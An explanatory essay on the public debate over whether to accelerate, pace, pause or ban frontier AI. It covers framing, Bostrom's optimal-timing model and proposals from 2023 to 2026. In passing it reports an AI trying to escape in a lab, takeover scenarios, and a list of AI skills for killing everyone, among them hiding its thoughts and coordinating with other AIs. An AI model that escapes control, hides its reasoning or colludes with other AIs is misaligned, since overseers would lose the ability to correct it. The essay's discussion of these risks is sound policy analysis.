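# Faster, Slower or Stop: How AI Progress Is Argued in Public, and What Singularity and Race Language Does to the Debate

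## What the argument about AI's speed is, and what a frame is

Companies, most of them in the United States and China, release more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models every few months, and since 2023 people have argued in public about whether they should continue at that speed. Some people want AI built as fast as possible, for the medicines and economic growth they expect from it, or so that their own country has it first. Others want progress slow enough for safety research to keep up, and some want nobody to build the most powerful systems until scientists know how to control them. Journalists and politicians often place these views on a line from "accelerate" through "slow down" to "stop". But "slow down" covers several very different proposals, and a person can support one of them while thinking another useless or harmful.

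A few terms recur in all of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, so GPT-4, the OpenAI model that marked the frontier in March 2023, would no longer qualify. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An October 2025 public statement against building it set the bar a little higher, at systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

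Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this loop was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic, the AI company he runs. If the loop makes AI capability rise very rapidly, people call the result an intelligence explosion. The singularity is a predicted point beyond which AI-driven change is too fast or too strange for humans to foresee.

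### A short chronology

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit, bears the date 22 March. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
- October and November 2023: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, publishes *My techno-optimism*.
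- February 2025: US Vice President J. D. Vance speaks at the Paris AI summit.
- July 2025: the White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases its Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the signatories.
- 28 July 2026: employees of frontier AI companies publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures by the count in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).
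- 4 September 2026: the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws write to the companies, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorse it within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts.
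- November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation.

### Four meanings of "slow down"

| Proposal | Where it appeared | What stops | Whom it binds | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, by their own choice or, failing that, by government moratorium | After six months or more |
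| Conditional ban | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication; the text names no enforcer | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| Pacing | Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright; models improve more slowly | Anthropic first, then companies in democratic countries, then other states by agreement | No date; it lasts while safety work needs the time |
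| Means to pause later | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing | Nobody yet; the letter asks the US government to support an international effort | No end date, since nothing has begun |

The 2023 letter was narrower than its reputation suggests. It excluded "AI development in general" and aimed only to pause the training of models more powerful than the strongest one then on the market. It stood out because the pause would start immediately and last at least six months, regardless of what any particular model turned out to be capable of.

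Other researchers wanted test results, rather than a date, to trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers halt when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing to stop after a failed test does not commit anyone to stopping on a given date, though people who say that experts favour a pause sometimes have figures like this in mind.

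Signatories of the October 2025 statement disagreed about what to call it. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as The Daily Beast reported. The text supports both readings because it calls for a prohibition but sets two conditions for lifting it, agreement among scientists and agreement among the public. How close it comes to a permanent ban depends on how hard those conditions are to meet, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they had been met.

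Pacing is the proposal that people most easily mistake for a pause. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Under pacing, companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that they had. The hardest of the international agreements he suggested was a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which would slow the rate from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

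The July 2026 staff letter used the same verb for a smaller request. It asked for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this distinction was one of the letter's key moves, along with the choice of "pacing" over older words such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". People could sign without believing that the time to act had come. The signatories' comments support his view. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao signed because he thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive.

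The distinction was lost in public discussion. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use if slowing ever became necessary, but the article's headline included the phrase "AI slowdown plan". Altman, whose company had helped to shape the wording, told reporters that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September "pacing" meant actually going slower, so the meaning of a report that someone "supports pacing" depends on its date.

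### Frames

The choice between "pause" and "pacing" is a choice of frame. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the best-known definition of framing in 1993. In the passage that Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, framing means selecting some parts of a situation and making them prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy.

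The 2023 letter contains all four. The problem it describes is an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody understands, and the cause is the labs locked in that race. The moral judgement is that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions for everyone, and the remedy is the pause. If the race is between countries instead of companies, the same image becomes an argument against slowing down. When the heads of the big labs called for slower progress in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who replied that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up, Berkowitz reported.

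Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame, and *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the standard account. Equivalence framing states the same fact in different words. One count of the July 2026 letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, found 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of a combined staff of 26,259. A reporter could write that 4 percent of the staff had signed, or that 96 percent had not. Either number can be worked out from the other, but the first draws attention to the signers and the second to everyone else.

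In emphasis framing, people stress different considerations about the same issue. The July letter began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", though "that outcome is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the development of superintelligence halted, thought this was a very mild way to say that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He called a later phrase in the letter, "To realize AI's potential", a "framing device", because it assumes the potential is good. Mowshowitz found the criticism too harsh, though he too would have preferred "potential upside". A reader could accept both the letter's opening and Soares's version of it as true, but be far more worried by Soares's.

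This is why checking the facts does not settle a quarrel over frames. Most people who think about AI policy have several considerations to weigh, such as new medicines, jobs, the risk of losing control and the position of China, and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. A text that brings only one of these to mind can change their conclusion without saying anything false. Even a choice between two equivalent statements can carry information. Someone who reports that a third of voters oppose a policy, rather than that two thirds support it, gives a hint of where they stand, and Brugman cites research arguing that such pairs are therefore not fully equivalent to the listener.

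Metaphors are also frames, and each implies a standard of success. In a race, success is arriving first. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried that people judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether the planes run on time and do not crash. Each comparison fits part of the situation, but a delay for safety checks counts as falling behind in a race and as ordinary good practice at an airline.

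Researchers use experiments to test how much framing changes what people think, but they disagree about which of the two kinds of frame to use. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign different texts to respondents and compare the answers. Brugman summarises a review of political framing experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. Critics want researchers to stop using emphasis frames. They argue that the two texts contain different information, so a difference in the answers may come from what one group learned or was reminded of rather than from framing. Defenders reply that politicians and journalists don't limit themselves to logically equivalent sentences, so experiments that do will miss most of real debate. The defenders' point seems stronger for AI, at least if the aim is to study the debate people are having, because the race and the singularity are emphasis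 frames and have no logically equivalent sentence to test them against. The critics' worry still applies when interpreting the results.

### Doomers, decels and accelerationists

The names for the camps are frames applied to people. Around 2010, the British theorist Benjamin Noys brought "accelerationism" into use as a term of criticism for the idea, found in some radical philosophy, that the way past capitalism was to push it further. In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous technology enthusiasts on Twitter adopted the word, without the anti-capitalism, for their own movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc. Their opponents came to be called "decels", short for "decelerationists". "Doomer" came from internet forums of the 2000s about the world running out of oil, where members used it for people who expected civilisation to collapse.

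The labels reached a wider public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. A few months later, a column in the British magazine Prospect described the affair as an apparent clash between doomers on the board, who feared that AI could destroy humanity, and accelerationists, who thought they owed it to future generations to develop AI faster. The columnist sympathized with neither side and preferred to discuss the harm that biased systems do now. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, scholars whom the column cites, trace both camps to a single bundle of ideologies, which they reject.

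Accelerationists mostly chose their name, and Andreessen accepts it. "Decel" is an insult, and "doomer" usually comes from people who disagree with the person they are describing, so a writer who uses either as a neutral description takes a side. Amodei rejects "doomerism" for himself. In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he complained that it had often relied on language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and in the same essay he warned that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. By September he was noting that people were accusing Anthropic of "doomerism" because of its own warnings. The labels also fit some accelerationists poorly. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed the July letter, then reassured "my accelerationist followers" by promising to fight any pause that threatened to last forever.

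## The case for going faster

People who want AI built faster argue that waiting does harm, and that calls for a pause leave this out. Some count the people who will die before AI produces better medicine. Others fear that a society without growth will decay, that engineers cannot learn to make AI safe without building it, or that a pause, once begun, will never end. Competition with China is another argument for speed, with its own history. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. People who want AI soon also disagree about pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supported it with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Six days later, Kumar (2026) opposed it in TIME, in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*.

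### Lives and growth

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023) is the best-known statement of the argument from lives and growth. Andreessen wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that lasting growth comes from technology. He also wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and that a death a blocked AI would have prevented was a form of murder.

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, but a pause in AI development would add only the deaths that AI would have prevented in the meantime, and how many that would be is an empirical question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mostly favours fast development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would soon lower death rates much, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the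 world. A year's delay would add a full year of deaths only if AI would eventually have ended most disease and ageing, and if the delay postpones that by a full year.

Calling those deaths murder is a claim about values. Most legal systems treat killing a stranger as far more serious than failing to save one, and a company whose AI killed people would have done the more serious of the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants the United States and China to pause together. He accepts that AI could bring great abundance, but told Semafor that people who want to enjoy the growth "need to avoid the risks involved".

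### Stagnation

Effective accelerationists oppose slowing down because they believe that unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI, will solve poverty, war and climate change. They also believe that humanity needs this progress to survive and that it will eventually spread consciousness through the universe. In the movement's founding posts of 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and others justify these beliefs with thermodynamics. They argue that life, markets and intelligence are all ways in which matter organises itself to capture more energy, and that people should help the process along. They also say they have no special loyalty to biological bodies as carriers of intelligence.

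Even if the physics is right, that doesn't make the process good. People resist many natural tendencies, such as disease. Whether it matters that the minds filling the universe are human, or care about anything humans care about, is entirely a question of values.

Andreessen put the stagnation argument in economic terms, saying that societies "grow or die". An academic version is easier to test. In a 2020 model that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when it can already build technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to spend much on protecting itself. Faster growth can shorten that period and so improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the danger at first. The argument depends on richer societies spending more on safety. It also concerns growth in general, and may not apply to a technology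 that is itself the main hazard.

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones analyzed an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long such an AI is worth running depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces mortality, a much higher risk becomes tolerable. For people who are already comfortable, then, longer life is a much stronger reason to accept the risk than more income.

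### Bostrom's optimal timing

Bostrom's 2026 paper also centres on longer life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation, though refusing it is dangerous too.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. The idea was not new to him. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that the person-affecting view favours speed, since people now alive may die before technology can save them. The book, however, prioritised reducing the risk of extinction.

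The argument depends heavily on assumptions about lifespan. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching now carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, against 40 years for never launching. Launching therefore gives a longer expected life whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which lowers the limit to one in three.

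Each figure is only the level of risk below which average lifespan rises, and nobody has to find that risk acceptable. As Bostrom notes, few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so he goes on to ask when. Suppose people die at a constant yearly rate *m₀* before superintelligence (1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 years) and *m₁* after it (1 in 1,400). Suppose also that the risk at launch starts at *p₀* and shrinks at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. Each year of waiting then gains some safety and loses some people. Expected lifespan is greatest after a delay of

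*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

years, or with no delay if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays, in years:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 30% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 0.7 |
| 20% | none | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | none | 9.4 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
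| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 1.9 |

At a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves, because the delay barely reduces the risk. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense when safety progress is moderate or slow and the starting risk is high.

The best launch date also depends on value judgments. Caring less about distant years or disliking gambles with one's life moves it later. Giving extra weight to the worst off moves it earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Bostrom finds that these changes shift the dates, but that modest delays generally remain best.

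The table is based on the assumption that safety research is equally productive at all times. Bostrom drops that assumption and advises hurrying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and then pausing, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it is built, but before it is widely released, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months after AGI is built, fast for perhaps another year, and with diminishing returns later. A month of waiting therefore adds the most safety just after AGI arrives. Reaching AGI sooner saves lives, and pausing at that stage for months or a few years removes much of the danger.

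An accelerationist who cites the paper also has to accept the pause, since rushing to AGI and releasing it at once would skip the period when safety work is most effective. It is doubtful that the pause would happen. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on precautions, and he puts current leads at a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research as soon as possible. They disagree on the factual question of how much a few months with the finished system would improve safety. Nobody can measure that yet, which seems a reason not to rely entirely on the improvement being large.

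Other critics reject the exercise. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A participant in the online discussion of the paper expected people to quote its surgery metaphor as a vague case for speed, though the calculation sets aside nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. He had also meant to analyse the impersonal perspective, but he explains in a preface to the online version that he left it out to keep the paper shorter, and that the work "might never get done".

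### One year of waiting

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see where people part ways. Suppose a developer could launch superintelligence today, with a chance *p* of a catastrophe that kills everyone, or could wait a year. Let *m* be the share of people who die in an ordinary year, and *D* the amount by which the wait reduces *p*. If the launch is today, a person now alive comes through it with probability 1 − *p*. If it is in a year, that person has to survive the year first, so the probability is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *D*). Waiting is better when

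*D*(1 − *m*) > *m*(1 − *p*).

About 0.73 percent of the world's people die each year. If *p* is 20 percent, *D* must exceed about 0.6 percentage points, so a year of safety research only has to bring the risk below about 19.4 percent.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent would raise it to about 2.1 points. At that constant rate, people would live another 40 years on average, but the world's population is young, and far fewer than one person in 40 will die this year. The difference matters a lot for short delays. When a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the table is eight months. With a death rate of 0.73 percent, the same formula gives nearly twelve years, or somewhat less if it accounts for people aging while they wait. So even on the person-affecting view, the case for hurrying is weaker than the table suggests.

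The estimate of *p* matters just as much. If *p* is smaller than *m*, more people would die during a year's wait than the launch would be expected to kill, so waiting isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a thousand and counts only people alive now should want to launch at once, and may have the same values as somebody who puts it at 20 percent. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years, but he wants AI companies to be able to delay when a risky situation comes up. An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

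If future generations count, the question becomes whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths do not affect that, so *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works through an example in which that chance is 0.1 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year. The bar for waiting one year drops from 0.6 points to 0.08. Humanity's odds are then best if the launch waits until the risk has fallen to about 1 percent, which takes around 29 years from a start of 20 percent. At present death rates, about 1.8 billion people would die in the meantime. Better evidence about AI would not settle whether to put the chances of people who do not exist yet ahead of those lives, because that dispute is about values.

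Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that it is rational for people who value only their own survival to accept bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might sometimes tempt them to launch AI sooner.

Waiting can also be dangerous. If a year's delay adds a 1 percent chance of some other disaster, the bar rises to 1.4 points for people now alive and to 0.9 points when humanity's survival is at stake, so the downside of waiting is no longer negligible even on the long view. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including research moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and chips and algorithms continuing to improve so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, worries about enforcement. He said at a November 2026 panel that a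 training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

Supporters of a pause reply that states control nuclear material and chemical weapons without total surveillance, and that large data centres are no harder to control for now. They add that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, which is a reason to design a better one. That is fair, but no design can guarantee success, so anyone weighing a real proposal has to include the chance that it goes wrong.

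### Learning by building

Some accelerationists think delay makes AI no safer, which amounts to setting *D* at zero. *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, from the news digest Improve the News, includes one version of this argument, that defences against misuse need "hands-on experience" and that regulating what nobody has built yet is backwards. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists related arguments against slowing down. Faster work might make progress smoother, with fewer sudden jumps. Or safety research might go best just before the dangerous system exists, in which case the right strategy would be to get as close as possible and then stop.

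That strategy is close to Bostrom's, and it is a reason to build and study a system, not necessarily to release it. Developers do learn things from a release that they can't learn in a laboratory, because strangers will try abuses that nobody inside thought of. But they can learn this way only if people survive the mistakes. Developers can repair a failed fraud filter the following week, but they might get no second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. So the argument is strong for the misuse of today's models and weak for the final step to superintelligence, which is the subject of Bostrom's calculation.

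As a middle course, Bostrom models a developer who tests a system before release, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly. On average this beats any launch date fixed in advance, even though the tests he imagines are crude. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

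### Lost momentum

The newest argument is that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post of 30 November on the forum LessWrong, starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI gets better mainly because developers use more computing power. On that view, only two forces drive progress. Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips, is slow and steady, while investment is faster but depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. The post attributes the recent, seemingly exponential progress to the growth in investment. Investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably leave only Moore's law to drive progress. The post also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction now.

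That last claim is about values, and the rest is a forecast that could fail at several points. Better algorithms also drive progress, and they need not stop when investors lose confidence. Even if the winter came, Moore's law would go on, and the post itself grants that it works in the long run, so the result would be a long delay rather than a permanent stop. The forecast is also in tension with Bostrom's worry that AI would leap ahead after a pause, because a pause might lead to either a collapse or a leap but can hardly make both likely.

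A pause would become permanent only if people kept choosing it. Some expect that they would, and cite nuclear energy and human genetic enhancement, which public opposition held back for decades. Bostrom suggests another mechanism, in which people hesitate like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefit distant, so they say "not today". If the decision-makers are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

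In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls the fear that a halt to AI would be permanent "kind of crazy". She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable, and that there is little reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a later one.

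Her reply works as long as the later society is free to choose. Some plans for a pause would restrict that freedom. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a global pause that would ideally last decades, and that some of its supporters would "fortify" to last indefinitely. Other plans are designed to be easy to reverse. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research and resume it if the others do not follow. Its staff would move to safety research and products, which would keep the teams together and presumably preserve much of the revenue. Irving concedes that a company may be no more willing to accept such a pause than an unconditional one, because its leaders would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

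## The case for stopping

Bostrom's calculation depends on the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone, which nobody knows. People who want AI development stopped treat this ignorance as their main reason. They argue that superintelligence may be only a few years away, that nobody can show it would stay under human control, and that people could not expect to regain control once they lost it. They therefore put the burden of proof on the builders, who should have to show that it is safe before going further, as a drug company does before it sells a medicine.

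### Where opponents disagree

Some opponents dispute the timing. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure meant society needed a serious plan. Decker, who sees no danger of extinction in the next few years, has more reason to wait for better evidence.

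Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training models from human feedback, disagrees with those who think that developers can keep such a system under control. According to Patel's summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of working on superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, considers the companies' plans plausible, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, according to an interview by Tom Reed. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the quarrel is about whether to continue until somebody convinces developers that AI can't be built safely, as Amodei would, or to stop until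 somebody shows that it can, as Irving would.

People argue less about the claim that a loss of control would be permanent, partly because permanence is almost built into the definition of "takeover". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano uses the word to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run things, and a person who wanted to stop them would do no better than one person against the US military.

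The rule about who bears the burden of proof is a value judgment, and it assumes that stopping is fairly safe. Bostrom rejects that assumption because people die while they wait. wolajacy goes further and writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Grace replies that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that clumsy regulation would mostly just slow AI down. Her reply is convincing if the risk is several percent or more, but much less convincing to someone who thinks the risk is tiny and counts only people now alive.

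Even someone who accepts every step can oppose a halt, as Patel does, because it might fail or make matters worse. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defends his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 and takes the risk of a takeover seriously, but he thinks pausing now would increase that risk.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter already put the burden of proof on developers. Its signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and they wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. Systems that followed the rules were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which would hold developers to the standard that prosecutors must meet in a criminal court. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at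 some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories wrote that "that point is now".

Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. Within days, the institute had to explain how narrow its request was, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

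No major lab paused, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. The six-month term was also hard to defend. Labs often need about that long to prepare their next large training run, so a pause could have passed without delaying anything. Many signatories wanted something else, such as a later pause with more advanced models to study, a halt until a regulator existed, or no further progress.

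*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues for stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and understanding of AI. They reason that engineers grow these models through training instead of designing them part by part, and so can't choose exactly what goals the models end up with. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI trying to escape in a laboratory can seem "kind of cute" now, because it is nowhere near succeeding. If developers make the same sort of system far smarter, he expects it to rearrange the world for its own purposes, "and we die as a side effect".

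The argument is weakest where it moves from an AI that doesn't want exactly what its makers intended to one that leaves no room for people at all. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current models mostly seem quite nice. It must count for something, but good behaviour from a system that people can still correct or switch off is limited evidence about one that they can't. A wide range of estimates is therefore plausible, and the book's near-certainty is at one end of it.

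The stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The statement does not depend on near-certainty. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians and public figures from left and right. The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the number on the 2023 letter.

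The first condition for lifting the prohibition is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Proof that a safe method exists would not be enough, since scientists would also have to expect developers to use it. The second condition, "strong public buy-in", allows the public to refuse even a safe superintelligence. A technical breakthrough could therefore satisfy the scientists and leave the ban in place. People who think the decision belongs to everyone would see this as an advantage, while those who count the lives lost to delay would see it as a serious drawback.

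### What people asked for in 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and model reviews in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would imprison violators for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Supporters of a ban were also active in Britain, where a bill had the same aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

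The bill sets a lower bar for superintelligence than the 2025 statement does. In its sponsors' summary, the term covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Hodak says today's models already count as AGI. Anyone who agrees with him could read the bill as a ban on products now on sale, with no condition for lifting it.

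Irving also wants a pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and expects human actions in the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. According to a summary by *Media Monitor* (2026), he lists four kinds of skill that would let an AI kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. He argues that companies are already training for abilities very close to these.

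At the DealBook Summit in November, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and develop narrow ones, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, Constantin reported, but he said the companies had blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before the panel, according to its moderator.

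Christiano gave the most widely reported warning and asked for the narrowest halt. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". A week later he told Patel that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he thought this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the request as a pause until both security and alignment (making AI pursue what people intend) are ready. That could take far longer, because nobody knows when alignment will be ready.

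None of the four would be satisfied with pacing alone, though Christiano's halt is close to it in length. The Future of Life Institute took a similar view in September, when *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### How advocates word the case

Extinction has become more prominent in the argument for stopping. The 2023 letter began its list of dangers with propaganda and lost jobs, and never used the word "extinction" in its main text. The 2025 statement listed "even potential human extinction" last, after economic obsolescence and lost freedoms. Irving begins with everyone dying, which is also in the book's title.

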